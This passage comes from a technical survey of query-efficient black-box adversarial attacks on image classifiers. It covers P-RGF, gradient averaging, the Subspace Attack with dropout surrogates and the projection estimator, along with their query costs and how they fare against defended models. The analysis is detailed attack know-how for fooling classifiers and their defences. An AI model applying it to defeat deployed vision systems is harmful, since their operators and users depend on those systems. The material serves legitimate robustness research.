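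Cheng and colleagues do not explain this pattern. For the versions without the grid, the noise calculation from the previous section offers a plausible explanation. P-RGF uses v only through the slopes it measures, which the defence corrupts. Gradient averaging also adds v directly, free of noise. Suppose α = 0.01 and the noise is strong enough to halve the attacker's estimate of α. P-RGF then has a quality of about 57 millionths, while gradient averaging has a quality of about 97 millionths, even though it gives v too little weight (0.27).

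JPEG compression can distort measured slopes much as random noise does, although it adds no randomness. With σ = 0.0001·√D, a query along a random direction typically changes each pixel value by 0.0001, about a fortieth of a grey level in an 8-bit image. Compression rounds away many changes of this size and turns others into larger jumps.

The grid makes random directions more informative, so noise does less damage to them. If the grid's subspace contains 9.8% of the gradient's squared length, as assumed in *attack.py*, noise that cuts the quality of 50 ordinary random directions to a quarter cuts the quality of 50 grid directions only to about 54%. Adding v directly is therefore less of an advantage, and the accumulated errors in v may matter more, especially since attacks on defended classifiers tend to be long. This would explain why P-RGF, which relies less on v, did better with the grid.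 It is only a hypothesis, and testing it would require measuring α and the direction of the total displacement during attacks on the defended models.

The denoiser is a neural network that neither adds noise nor rounds the image, so its results need a different explanation. Under the ℓ2 norm, the surrogate raised P-RGF's success rate against this defense only from 50.3% to 51.4%, while the grid alone raised it to 83.7%. A denoiser removes fine-grained noise more easily than smooth changes, so the gradient of the defended classifier probably contains mostly coarse patterns, which a search along grid directions can find.

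### What the 2022 journal version added

Dong and colleagues published an extended version of the work in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2022. It presents gradient averaging as a main method alongside biased sampling, and adds tests on CIFAR-10, different surrogates and a way of combining several surrogates.

Averaging the surrogates' gradients is the simplest way to combine them, but it gives a poor surrogate as much influence as a good one. Dong and colleagues instead use the gradients to construct perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space. They use one query per vector to measure the slope of the target's loss along it, add the vectors weighted by their slopes, and scale the sum to length 1. The result is the best approximation to the true gradient within that space, and its squared cosine with the true gradient is the sum of the perpendicular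 vectors' squared cosines. It serves as v in either method.

Suppose two surrogate gradients are perpendicular to each other and have cosines of 0.020 and 0.005 with the true gradient. Their plain average has a cosine of 0.0177, which is below the 0.0192 threshold at which P-RGF stops sampling random directions. The weighted combination has a cosine of 0.0206, which is above the threshold, so P-RGF skips the sampling, saving 50 queries while using one extra.

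The table gives the mean number of queries for P-RGF under the ℓ2 norm, with medians in brackets. Success rates were between 98.1% and 100%.

| Surrogates | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 745 (320) | 331 (182) | 265 (132) |
| Inception-v4 | 673 (252) | 350 (184) | 386 (234) |
| Both, plain average | 592 (188) | 290 (132) | 282 (130) |
| Both, weighted by slopes | 348 (94) | 163 (59) | 151 (70) |
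| Both and Inception-ResNet-v2, weighted by slopes | 198 (50) | 93 (40) | 103 (40) |

A single surrogate worked better when it came from the target's own family, as Inception-v4 did for Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 did for ResNet-50. Using more surrogates had a larger effect. With three, P-RGF used 73% fewer queries on Inception-v3 than with ResNet-152 alone. Gradient averaging again did about as well, with mean query counts of 191, 89 and 96 on the three targets.

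With several surrogates, the coarse grid made the attack less efficient. With three, P-RGF took 198 queries on Inception-v3 without the grid and 296 with it. Dong and colleagues explain that grid directions improve the estimate, so under the formula the attacker uses v alone less often. The attacker then makes another 50 queries for an improvement too small to justify them. This happens because λ* is chosen to give the best estimate from a given q instead of the most progress per query.

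Gradient averaging had a much clearer advantage on CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues attacked three classifiers on all 10,000 test images, with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, a Wide ResNet as the surrogate, and the margin loss instead of cross-entropy. Against a ResNet-50, RGF took an average of 460 queries, P-RGF 268, and gradient averaging 173, and all three methods succeeded on 99.9% of images. Against the other two classifiers, P-RGF took an average of 220 and 187 queries, and gradient averaging took 168 and 146.

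The lower dimension of CIFAR-10 images (3,072) should not by itself favour gradient averaging. As long as D is much larger than q, the relative quality of the two methods depends almost entirely on the ratio of α to B, and a smaller D changes B without making either method better at a given ratio. The surrogate's cosine may have been in the middle range, where the two methods differ most, more often on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

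### Later attacks and comparisons

*Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proposes SWITCH, which by default takes the P-RGF step that needs the fewest queries. At each step the attacker moves along the surrogate gradient, checks whether the target's loss has risen, and considers the opposite direction if it has not, which takes one or two queries in total. A variant, SWITCH_RGF, falls back on an RGF estimate when neither direction raises the loss. SWITCH doesn't estimate α, so it avoids the errors discussed in the previous section, but it also follows gradients that P-RGF would treat as too weak. At α = 0.005, SWITCH would get a quality of 25 millionths from at most two queries, while P-RGF would use 52 queries to get 191 millionths. SWITCH therefore gains more per query at that step, but it is more exposed to persistent errors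 in v. The paper claims state-of-the-art performance among score-based attacks.

*Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (2024) uses the surrogate's whole loss function instead of its gradient at one point. The method, P-BO, models the target's loss with a Gaussian process, which predicts the loss at untested images and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. P-BO starts with the surrogate's loss as its prediction and corrects it after each query. It chooses the next image to query by maximising a function of these predictions. The theoretical bound on its regret, the shortfall from choosing suboptimal images, grows with the distance between the two loss functions, so a bad surrogate can make the attack less effective. P-BO therefore adjusts a coefficient on the surrogate's loss during the attack, which serves the same purpose as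 λ* in P-RGF. The paper reports fewer queries and higher success rates.

Comparing published results from different papers is risky. *Back in Black* (Mahmood et al., 2021) surveys 20 black-box attacks, including P-RGF. It notes that papers proposing new attacks often omit comparisons with other leading methods, and that results are comparable only if the attackers have similar knowledge and constraints. P-RGF requires a surrogate model, which many competing attacks do not.

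One recent test nevertheless comes close to the conditions of the 2019 experiments. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) attacked Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images, also with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. They tested only attacks that need no surrogate or prior training, so they did not include P-RGF. The Square attack succeeded on 99.6% of images with an average of 221 queries. In the 2019 experiments, P-RGF with the grid succeeded on 97.3% with an average of 812, and gradient averaging with the grid on 98.4% with an average of 772. SimBA, another attack without a surrogate, did worse than both, succeeding on 84.8% with an average of 1,567.

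The images and implementations differed, and Krone and colleagues used only images that the target classified correctly, but these differences are unlikely to explain a more than threefold gap in queries. P-RGF with a single surrogate therefore no longer appears competitive with the best surrogate-free attacks under the ℓ∞ norm. The comparison does not cover the ℓ2 norm or attacks with several surrogates. Using several surrogates greatly reduced P-RGF's query count in the 2022 tests.

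Surrogates may be less useful against newer architectures. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, limited attacks to 100 queries per image and tested several that rely on previously learned information, though not P-RGF. MCGAttack, which learns from surrogate models before the attack, succeeded on 82.6% of images against ResNet-50, 49.4% against ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and 23.8% against Swin (a transformer). Part of the drop is because the newer models are harder to fool in general. The success rate of AdvFlow, which uses a pre-trained generative model instead of surrogate classifiers, also fell, from 18.6% on ResNet-50 to 5.8% on ConvNeXt and 4.1% on Swin.

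With a limit of 100 queries, P-RGF could take only one step with 50 sampled directions after its initial estimate of the gradient's length. Its success would then depend almost entirely on how well v matched the target's gradient. The medians of 40 to 50 queries with three surrogates suggest that P-RGF could work within this limit against older convolutional networks. Attacks on transformers would require a surrogate with similar gradients.

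## The Subspace Attack: searching only among surrogate gradients

P-RGF and gradient averaging both combine a surrogate gradient with random directions. The Subspace Attack of Yan and colleagues, presented at the same 2019 conference as P-RGF, uses no random directions. The attacker holds several surrogates, which the paper calls reference models, and uses queries only to learn how to combine their gradients.

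The Subspace Attack searches only in the span of the surrogate gradients, which is the set of all vectors the attacker can build by adding multiples of them together. Guided ES also concentrates its search on such a span, but by default it keeps some variance in every other direction.

### Attacks confined to random subspaces

Yan and colleagues first tested how much of the image space an attack needs to search. They attacked a wide residual network (WRN) that classifies CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions. For each of 1,000 test images, they drew m random, mutually perpendicular directions and kept them for the whole attack. They ran the bandit attack of Ilyas and colleagues using only combinations of these directions, with a limit of 2,000 queries.

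Above about m = 500, the failure rate and the mean and median query counts barely changed. At m = 2,000, the attack failed on about 10% of images, roughly as often as in the full space. Yan and colleagues conclude that the problem may have a much lower intrinsic dimension than 3,072.

A linear loss with no special structure would give a similar result, however. Suppose the attacker draws q directions uniformly from a subspace of dimension m, and let ρ² be the share of the true gradient's squared length inside the subspace. Theorem 1 of the P-RGF paper then gives a quality of

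qρ² / (m + q − 1).

A random subspace contains a share ρ² = m/D on average, so the average quality is (q/D) · m/(m + q − 1). For q = 50 and D = 3,072, this is 0.0028 at m = 10, 0.0109 at m = 100, 0.0148 at m = 500 and 0.0160 in the full space. These figures are only a guide because the bandit attack builds its estimate differently. However, they level off at about the same dimension as the measured results.

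The formula also shows why random subspaces save no queries. A smaller subspace is easier to search but contains proportionally less of the gradient, so on average the quality never exceeds that of the full space. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), which measures how attack success varies with the dimension of random subspaces, notes that specific subspaces can probably do better. To save queries, the attacker needs a subspace with a large ρ² for its dimension.

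### Subspaces spanned by surrogate gradients

For the second experiment, Yan and colleagues collected nine surrogates: AlexNet, four VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers, and four ResNets with 20 to 56 layers. They added these models' gradients to the subspace one at a time, from the deepest model to the shallowest, and attacked the WRN again.

In the conference version of their paper, Yan and colleagues compare subspaces built from random directions, surrogate gradients computed once on the clean image, and surrogate gradients recomputed at every step. The attack failed much less often with recomputed gradients than with either alternative. Fixed gradients probably do worse because they describe the loss around the original image, and the attack soon moves away from it.

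Yan and colleagues also scaled the WRN's true gradient to length 1, projected it onto each subspace, and measured the squared length of the residual, which is 1 − ρ². For nine random directions, this would average 0.997. It was smaller for the surrogate gradients, but the plot's axis runs only from 0.86 to 1.00, so even the span of nine surrogate gradients seems to have contained no more than about 14% of the true gradient's squared length.

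That is still a large share for nine dimensions, since a random subspace would need about 430 to contain as much. With ρ² = 0.14, m = 9 and q = 50, the formula gives a quality of 0.12, more than seven times that of uniform sampling. If the nine gradients were perpendicular and contributed equally, each would have a cosine of about 0.12 with the WRN's gradient.

### The algorithm

The attack reuses the bandit attack's running estimate ĝ of the target's gradient, which starts at zero. The only change is in the direction the attacker tests. The bandit attack draws it at random, while the Subspace Attack takes it from a surrogate. Each step has six parts:

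1. Choose one of the surrogates at random.
2. Compute its gradient u at the current image x′, with some of the network's units switched off.
3. Form the two vectors ĝ + τu and ĝ − τu, where τ is a small number, and scale each to length 1. Call the results p₊ and p₋.
4. Query the target at x′ + δp₊ and x′ + δp₋, where δ is another small number.
5. Add a multiple of u to the running estimate: ĝ ← ĝ + η_g · [f(x′ + δp₊) − f(x′ + δp₋)]/(τδ) · u.
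6. Move every pixel value by η in the direction given by the sign of the corresponding entry of ĝ, then clip the image to the perturbation budget and the valid pixel range.

At the first step ĝ is zero, so p₊ and p₋ point along u and −u. The two queries show which of these directions raises the loss, and the image moves accordingly. This step is a transfer attack that also checks the sign of u, much like a P-RGF step that returns v.

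At later steps the queries do not measure the slope along u itself. They test whether adding some of u to ĝ would make ĝ point more steeply uphill. Let p be ĝ scaled to length 1. Once ĝ is long compared with τu, the multiplier of u in part 5 is approximately

(2η_g/‖ĝ‖) · u·(∇f − (p·∇f)p).

The vector in the last bracket is the part of the true gradient perpendicular to the current estimate, so each update adds only what is missing from the estimate. If u points in the same direction as ĝ, the two queries return the same loss and u adds nothing.

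### Why one gradient per step suffices

Computing all the surrogates' gradients at every step and testing a random combination of them would take a lot of memory and computation, so Yan and colleagues avoid it. They compare their procedure to coordinate descent, an optimisation method that improves one variable at a time.

Using all the surrogates' gradients at once would not give the attacker more information. The difference between two queries is a single number, whether the tested direction comes from one surrogate or five. The attacker can use it to decide how much of that direction to add to the running estimate, but not to tell which surrogate's gradient helped. The running estimate still combines contributions from all the surrogates over successive steps, which works as long as the target's gradient changes slowly.

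In an ablation with five surrogates and the WRN as the target, testing one gradient at a time took about as many queries as testing a random combination of all five. Testing one at a time took an average of 392 queries and a median of 60, while the combination took an average of 389 and a median of 62. Both versions failed on 0.3% of images, but the combination took much longer to run.

### What lies outside the span

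If part of the target's gradient lies outside the span of the surrogate gradients, no number of queries can recover it. Cheng and colleagues proved in 2021 that the best estimate from a set of queried directions is the projection of the true gradient onto the span of those directions. The cosine between that projection and the true gradient is ρ, so an estimate from the nine surrogates above can reach a cosine of at most about 0.37.

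Consider an image with only three pixel values and a target whose loss is

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 12x₃.

Its gradient is (3, 4, 12), which has length 13. The attacker starts from x = (0, 0, 0) and may move a distance of at most 1. The two surrogates have gradients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which span the plane x₃ = 0.

The best direction in this plane is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Moving along it raises the loss by 5 per unit of distance, compared with 13 along the true gradient. The cosine between the two directions is 5/13, or 0.385, close to the cap for the nine surrogates. If the target misclassifies the image once the loss has risen by 4, the attack succeeds after a move of 0.8. But if the loss has to rise by 6, no image in the plane within the budget is adversarial, although a move of only 0.5 along the third axis would be enough.

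The attacker cannot detect the problem from the query results. When ĝ points along (0.6, 0.8, 0), the missing part of the gradient is (0, 0, 12), which is perpendicular to both surrogate gradients. The two losses at each step are then practically equal, so the estimate stops changing, just as it would if it were perfect. Every image the attacker has queried has x₃ = 0, so none of the results depends on the third pixel.

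In practice, attacks under the ℓ∞ norm step partly outside the span, because they move the image along the signs of ĝ rather than ĝ itself. If the entries of ĝ are roughly normally distributed, the cosine between ĝ and its signs is about 0.80, so about 36% of each step's squared length is orthogonal to ĝ. But the attack doesn't use any measurements to choose this part of the step, so it is unlikely to recover much of the target model's gradient that lies outside the span.

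### Widening the span with dropout

Adding more surrogates would widen the span, but an attacker may not have any more. Yan and colleagues instead get many different gradients from each surrogate by using dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. Researchers normally use dropout during training to keep a network from relying too much on a few units, but here the attacker applies it to a surrogate that is already trained. Each random selection of units leaves a slightly different network with a slightly different gradient. In ResNet surrogates, the attacker also removes whole blocks of layers at random.

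The dropout rate starts at 5% and increases by one percentage point per step until it reaches 50%, which takes 45 steps, or 90 queries. Attacks on easy images therefore use surrogates that are almost intact, and the search widens the longer an attack continues. With surrogates trained on 2,000 images, the median attack on the WRN ended after 30 steps, when the rate was about a third.

Random vectors would also widen the span, but Yan and colleagues found that adding them did not help much. The span of ten random vectors captures on average only about 0.3% of the gradient's squared length on CIFAR-10 and 0.004% on Inception-v3, and testing each vector takes two queries. A network with some units missing can still recognise many images, so its gradient, unlike a random vector, reflects features that matter for classification. The projection estimator, covered in the next section, does add random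 directions, which give it a guarantee that the Subspace Attack lacks.

Dropout greatly reduced the failure rate. The attack failed on 9.6% of images with five surrogates and no dropout, but on only 0.6% with a single VGG-19 network and dropout. With dropout, adding more surrogates hardly mattered. The failure rate was 0.4% with three VGG networks and 0.3% with all five surrogates, differences of a few images out of 1,000, and the mean number of queries fell only from 400 to 392.

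Yan and colleagues attribute the improvement from dropout to better alignment between the span of the surrogate gradients and the target's gradient. They found that most of the gradients produced with dropout were linearly independent, but the span of independent gradients does not necessarily contain more of the target's gradient. Dropout could also help by preventing the same error in a surrogate's gradient from recurring at every step. Measuring the projection residual with and without dropout would help distinguish the two explanations.

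### Results against the bandit attack

The main tests used 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset, the margin loss and a limit of 10,000 queries. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel value could change by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. The surrogates were AlexNet and the four VGG networks for CIFAR-10, and ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers for ImageNet.

The targets were newer and more accurate than the surrogates. Two of them, GDAS and PNAS-Net, came from automated architecture searches, so their structure differed considerably from the surrogates'. The table gives the mean and median query counts for successful untargeted attacks, followed by the failure rate.

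| Target | NES | Bandit attack | Subspace Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN (CIFAR-10) | 1,882 / 1,300 / 3.5% | 713 / 266 / 1.2% | 392 / 60 / 0.3% |
| GDAS (CIFAR-10) | 1,032 / 800 / 0.0% | 373 / 128 / 0.0% | 250 / 58 / 0.0% |
| PyramidNet (CIFAR-10) | 1,571 / 1,300 / 5.1% | 1,160 / 610 / 1.2% | 555 / 184 / 0.7% |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 1,427 / 800 / 19.3% | 887 / 222 / 4.2% | 462 / 96 / 1.1% |
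| PNAS-Net (ImageNet) | 2,182 / 1,300 / 38.5% | 1,437 / 552 / 12.1% | 680 / 160 / 4.2% |
| SENet (ImageNet) | 1,759 / 900 / 17.9% | 1,055 / 300 / 6.4% | 456 / 66 / 1.9% |

On Inception-v3, the Subspace Attack averaged 462 queries and failed on 1.1% of images, compared with 887 queries and 4.2% for the bandit attack. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries gives averages of about 567 and 1,270. The two attacks share the same update rule, so most of the difference must come from the choice of directions. On ImageNet, however, the bandit attack also searched within a subspace, because it worked on a coarse grid of 50 × 50 pixels.

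The means are far above the medians. Half of the successful attacks on Inception-v3 needed no more than 96 queries, so a minority must have needed many hundreds or thousands. The surrogates seem to guide the search well on most images and poorly on the rest.

In targeted attacks on the three CIFAR-10 classifiers, the improvement over the bandit attack was smaller. The Subspace Attack lowered the mean number of queries by 13% to 28% and the median by 36% to 54%. On the WRN it needed an average of 4,360 queries and failed on 4.4% of images, compared with 5,003 queries and 6.3% for the bandit attack. The smaller improvement fits the earlier observation that transfer is less reliable for targeted attacks. With the original learning rate of 100 for the running estimate, the bandit attack did worse than NES, so Yan and colleagues reduced the rate to 1 for both attacks.

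They also attacked a version of Inception-v3 hardened by ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples made on other models and is meant to make transferred examples less effective. The median stayed at 96 queries, but the mean rose to 607 and the failure rate to 2.6%. The bandit attack averaged 931 queries and failed on 3.2% of images. The defence thus made the difficult images harder to attack, but surrogate gradients were still useful.

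The only ℓ2 test was a targeted attack on a small CIFAR-10 network with an error rate of 22%. The Subspace Attack took an average of 69 queries and the bandit attack 206, and neither failed. But the ℓ2 budget of 4.6 was more than four times the one Dong and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, so the result is weak evidence about harder ℓ2 attacks.

### Surrogates trained on little data

An attacker rarely has the target's training data. For the main CIFAR-10 tests, Yan and colleagues trained the surrogates on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of only 2,000 images. They repeated the attack on the WRN with surrogates trained on 10,000 images that the target had not seen, and with others trained on the target's own 50,000 training images. The table gives the mean number of queries and the failure rate for three limits on the dropout rate.

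| Surrogates' training data | No dropout | Up to 20% | Up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 separate images | 519 / 9.6% | 380 / 0.9% | 392 / 0.3% |
| 10,000 separate images | 239 / 3.2% | 174 / 0.7% | 212 / 0.3% |
| The target's 50,000 images | 59 / 1.4% | 77 / 0.2% | 111 / 0.2% |

Better surrogates mainly reduce the number of queries, whereas the main benefit of dropout is that fewer attacks fail. With surrogates trained on the target's own training data and no dropout, the median attack took 12 queries, or six steps. Each step changed a pixel value by at most 1/255, so the median attack succeeded before any pixel reached its limit of 8/255.

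The best amount of dropout depends on the quality of the surrogates. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the weakest surrogates average 421 queries with up to 50% dropout and 467 with up to 20%. The strongest surrogates do better with less dropout, averaging 131 queries with up to 50% and 97 with up to 20%. When a surrogate's gradient is good, switching off half of its units discards useful information.

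On ImageNet, the surrogates were trained on 30,000 images from an additional dataset and 45,000 from the official validation set. A reviewer of the paper by Yan and colleagues doubted that a real attacker would have so many images and suggested that the extra information, rather than the method, explained the reduction in queries. Another called the comparison with NES and the bandit attack unfair because neither needs a surrogate. That reviewer proposed counting one query for each training image and dividing the total among the attacked images. With 2,000 training images and 1,000 attacks, this adds two queries per attack.

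Counting the same way adds 75 queries per attack on ImageNet, which raises the mean for Inception-v3 from 462 to 537, still well below 887. Whether training surrogates saves queries overall depends on how many images the attacker wants to change. At one query per training image, the queries saved would equal those used for training after seven attacks on the WRN, but only after about 180 on Inception-v3. An attacker who already has labelled images needs no queries to train the surrogates, and one who can download a suitable classifier needs no training data either.

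### The missing guarantee of reaching the optimum

In a footnote to their 2021 analysis, Cheng and colleagues object that restricting random search to a subspace prevents it from converging to the optimal solution. They cite the bandit attack and two other methods, but the objection also applies to the Subspace Attack. Their convergence bound for smooth convex functions requires the expected squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient to stay above some positive number. That number is q/D for q uniform directions made perpendicular to one another. No positive number is guaranteed if every direction comes from a surrogate, because the true gradient may be perpendicular to all of them.

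One reply is that the span keeps changing. The reviewer who asked for evidence that surrogate gradients transfer found the name "subspace attack" misleading because the directions were fixed in the first experiment but change at every step in the finished method. In the three-pixel example, suppose that after one step the first surrogate's gradient has turned from (1, 0, 0) to (0.8, 0, 0.6). The slope of the loss along this new direction is 9.6, and the slope along (0, 1, 0) is still 4. The projection of the gradient onto the new span has length √(9.6² + 4²) = 10.4, so the highest possible cosine rises from 0.385 to 0.8.

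Recomputing the gradients helps only if some surrogate's output depends on the third pixel value somewhere near the current image. If no surrogate's output depends on it, the third entry of their gradients is zero wherever the attacker computes them. Dropout cannot change that, since removing units from such a network does not make its output depend on the pixel. The guarantee therefore still does not hold with both remedies.

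Experiments on the WRN suggest that restricting the search to the span of the surrogate gradients can cause many failures, though dropout prevented nearly all of them on this target. With surrogates trained on 2,000 images and no dropout, the attack recomputed its gradients but still failed 9.6% of the time, eight times as often as the bandit attack, which searched the full space of CIFAR-10 images. With dropout, the failure rate fell to 0.3%, a quarter of the bandit attack's.

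A guarantee of eventual convergence also matters less to an attacker than it does in convex optimisation. The attacker needs to find any misclassified image within the perturbation budget before the queries run out, not the image with the highest loss. On PNAS-Net, with a limit of 10,000 queries, the bandit attack failed on 12.1% of images and the Subspace Attack failed on 4.2%.

The objection is stronger when the target relies on features that the surrogates do not use. The surrogates and the six main targets in these tests were all convolutional networks. Transformers process images differently, so their gradients may lie further outside the span of convolutional surrogates' gradients.

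### Other attacks that search among surrogate gradients

Dong and colleagues' slope-weighted combination of several surrogates also searches the span of the surrogate gradients, but it finds the best estimate in that span at every step. This takes k + 1 queries per step with k surrogates, while the Subspace Attack uses two and approaches the best combination gradually. P-RGF can then add random directions when the combination is poor, an option the Subspace Attack lacks.

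*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) addresses targets that return only a label. It obtains several directions from a single surrogate, without dropout, by computing the surrogate's gradient at different distances from the original image. Gradients computed near the original are almost parallel to the first one, so the attack selects from those computed further away.

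*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query-based attacks in a common framework. Among the score-based attacks, the researchers found the most promising group to be those that combine queries with surrogates, which include the Subspace Attack and P-RGF. A later method, MCG, performed best overall, with P-RGF close behind. They also found that ConvNeXt and a vision transformer resisted query-based attacks better than older networks such as ResNet-50.

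Attacks without surrogates have improved too. The Square attack averaged 221 queries in the 2026 tests on Inception-v3, less than half the Subspace Attack's 462. However, the surrogates used to get the 462 result were trained on only 75,000 images. On CIFAR-10, surrogates trained on the target's full training set reduced the mean number of queries by more than two thirds, so surrogates trained on the full ImageNet training set might close the gap.

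## The projection estimator: querying the surrogate direction separately

With the projection estimator, the attacker queries the transfer gradient v separately from random directions perpendicular to it, then weights every direction by the slope measured along it. This requires no estimate of α and no mixing weight. By contrast, P-RGF mixes v into every direction it queries, and the Subspace Attack searches only the span of its surrogates' gradients.

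Meier and colleagues proposed the estimator in 2019 as an improvement on Guided ES and tested it on training neural networks. They objected that Guided ES requires the user to know how biased the surrogate is, and that it cannot improve on the surrogate once the surrogate is good enough. *Improving Evolutionary Strategies With Past Descent Directions*, a shorter workshop version by Meier, Mujika and colleagues, includes the same objections. In 2021, Cheng and colleagues analysed how fast an optimiser converges with the projection estimator.

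### How the estimator works

At each step, the attacker does the following:

1. Scale the transfer gradient to length 1, which gives v, and measure the slope of the loss along it.
2. Draw q random vectors. Subtract from each its components along v and along the vectors already processed, and scale what is left to length 1. This gives r₁, …, r_q, which are perpendicular to v and to one another.
3. Measure the slope along each rᵢ.
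4. Return ĝ = (v·∇f)v + Σᵢ (rᵢ·∇f)rᵢ.

The estimator takes q + 2 queries with finite differences that share f(x). Meier and colleagues instead evaluate the function on both sides of the current point, which takes 2(q + 1) queries. Making the directions perpendicular takes on the order of q²D operations. Cheng and colleagues, who used 10 to 20 directions, consider this usually much less computation than the function evaluations.

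In the three-pixel example from the previous section, the loss is 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 12x₃, its gradient is (3, 4, 12), and the surrogates cover only the first two pixels. The best direction they offer is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), along which the slope is 5. Suppose the attacker draws a single random direction perpendicular to v and gets r = (−0.48, 0.36, 0.8), along which the slope is 9.6. The estimate is 5v + 9.6r = (−1.608, 7.456, 7.68), whose third component comes entirely from r. Its cosine with the true gradient is 0.83, compared with 0.38 for v alone and 0.74 for r alone. Adding v and r with equal weights would give 0.79, so weighting by the slopes helps.

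As in Guided ES, the sign of v makes no difference, because the measured slope corrects it.

### Why no other weights do better

The queried directions span a subspace A. Because v, r₁, …, r_q are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, the sum ĝ in step 4 is the projection of the true gradient ∇f onto A, which is the point in A closest to ∇f. The remainder, ∇f − ĝ, is perpendicular to every vector in A.

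Take any direction a in A, of length 1. Since the remainder contributes nothing to the inner product,

a·∇f = a·ĝ ≤ ‖ĝ‖.

The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the two sides are equal only if a points the same way as ĝ. Dividing by ‖∇f‖ turns the left side into the cosine between a and the true gradient. The highest cosine available in A is therefore ‖ĝ‖/‖∇f‖, and ĝ achieves it. With g again standing for the true gradient scaled to length 1, the squared cosine of ĝ is

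(v·g)² + Σᵢ (rᵢ·g)².

Each direction thus adds its squared cosine to the total. The first term is α², so the estimate is at least as good as v in every draw, not just on average.

The attacker could also step in a direction outside A, but the queries give no information about the slopes there. Cheng and colleagues add that a method whose step length is proportional to the slope would first have to measure the slope in that direction with another query. The attacker could then add the direction to A and project again, which would give a cosine at least as high.

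The queried directions do not have to be perpendicular for this to work. If they are u₁, …, u_m, the projection is Σ aᵢuᵢ, where the weights aᵢ solve the linear equations Σⱼ (uᵢ·uⱼ)aⱼ = uᵢ·∇f. With 50 directions, there are 50 equations in 50 unknowns.

### The expected quality

The true gradient g has a component α along v. The rest of it has squared length 1 − α² and lies in the (D − 1)-dimensional space perpendicular to v. Each rᵢ is equally likely to point anywhere in that space, so by symmetry it captures on average a fraction 1/(D − 1) of this squared length. Adding up the contributions gives the expected squared cosine,

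α² + (q/(D − 1))(1 − α²).

With α = 0, this is q/(D − 1), slightly more than the q/D of q uniform perpendicular directions. Raising α² can only increase it. The quality therefore never falls below that of q uniform directions, however bad the surrogate is. This guarantee requires one extra query, along v.

An attacker could instead have used that query on another random direction, for a quality of (q + 1)/D. The two options are equal at α² = 1/D, so querying v is worthwhile whenever v is better than a typical random direction. For an image with 268,203 dimensions, this means α > 0.0019.

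For small α, the formula is close to (q + α²D)/D. In other words, v is worth α²D random directions. At α = 0.01 and D = 268,203, that is about 27 directions for the price of one. With 50 directions in all, v and 49 random ones, the quality is

0.0001 + (49/268,202) × 0.9999 ≈ 0.000283.

Uniform sampling would need 76 directions to match the projection estimator's quality and 57 to match P-RGF's quality of 0.000213. The table compares the calculated qualities, in millionths, for 50 directions.

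| α | Uniform | P-RGF with the correct α | Projection estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 186 | 186 | 183 |
| 0.005 | 186 | 191 | 208 |
| 0.010 | 186 | 213 | 283 |
| 0.015 | 186 | 265 | 408 |
| 0.018 | 186 | 329 | 507 |
| 0.020 | 186 | 400 | 583 |

In the last row, P-RGF returns v and skips the random directions, so it uses two queries to the projection estimator's 51.

These qualities are almost the same as those of gradient averaging because the projection estimator combines v and the random estimate in nearly the best ratio for averaging. That ratio is the ratio of their cosines, α to B. In the projection estimator, the length of the part along v is proportional to α, and the length of the random part is, on average, nearly proportional to B. The measured slopes therefore set the ratio, so the attacker doesn't have to calculate it from an estimate of α.

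### Where biased sampling loses information

P-RGF has lower quality because it averages the directions it queries, not because it queries the wrong ones. A P-RGF attacker has the slopes along v and along 50 mixed directions, and could subtract the known contribution of v to get the slope along each random vector r. Projecting the gradient onto the span of v and the 50 random vectors would then give a quality of 0.000286 at α = 0.01. P-RGF gets 0.000213 from the same queries, about a quarter less.

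Multiplying out the average shows where it goes. The P-RGF estimate has three main parts:

- λα·v, the contribution of the surrogate.
- (1 − λ) times the average of (r·g)r, which is an ordinary random estimate of the rest of the gradient.
- √(λ(1 − λ))·α times the average of the vectors r, which is pure noise.

At α = 0.01 and the optimal weight of 0.0132, the noise has about 36% of the squared length of the random estimate. Lowering λ would reduce the noise but also shrink the surrogate's contribution, which is already too small. In biased sampling, λ controls both how much v contributes and how much noise it causes, so λ* is a compromise that measuring v separately makes unnecessary.

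### Several surrogates, and past estimates as priors

The same construction works for k surrogates. The attacker makes their gradients perpendicular to one another, measures the slope along each of the resulting k directions, and adds q random directions perpendicular to all of them. If ρ² is the share of the true gradient's squared length that lies in the span of the surrogate gradients, the expected quality is

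ρ² + (q/(D − k))(1 − ρ²).

Dong and colleagues' weighted combination of surrogates is the special case with q = 0. Cheng and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows only the k surrogate gradients cannot construct a better subspace to query, though they analyse only k = 1.

Each additional surrogate replaces one random direction, so it is worth including if the part of its gradient perpendicular to the others has a squared cosine above 1/D. A surrogate that adds a cosine of 0.005 on an Inception-v3 image is worth nearly seven random directions. A surrogate whose gradient is almost parallel to another's adds little, even if it is good on its own.

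The vector v can also come from the previous step's gradient estimate instead of a surrogate model, as Meier and colleagues propose. Each new estimate is at least as good as v, so information accumulates. On a linear function, the expected gap between the squared cosine and 1 is multiplied by 1 − q/(D − 1) at every step. On other functions, the gradient turns as the search moves, so part of the accumulated information becomes outdated.

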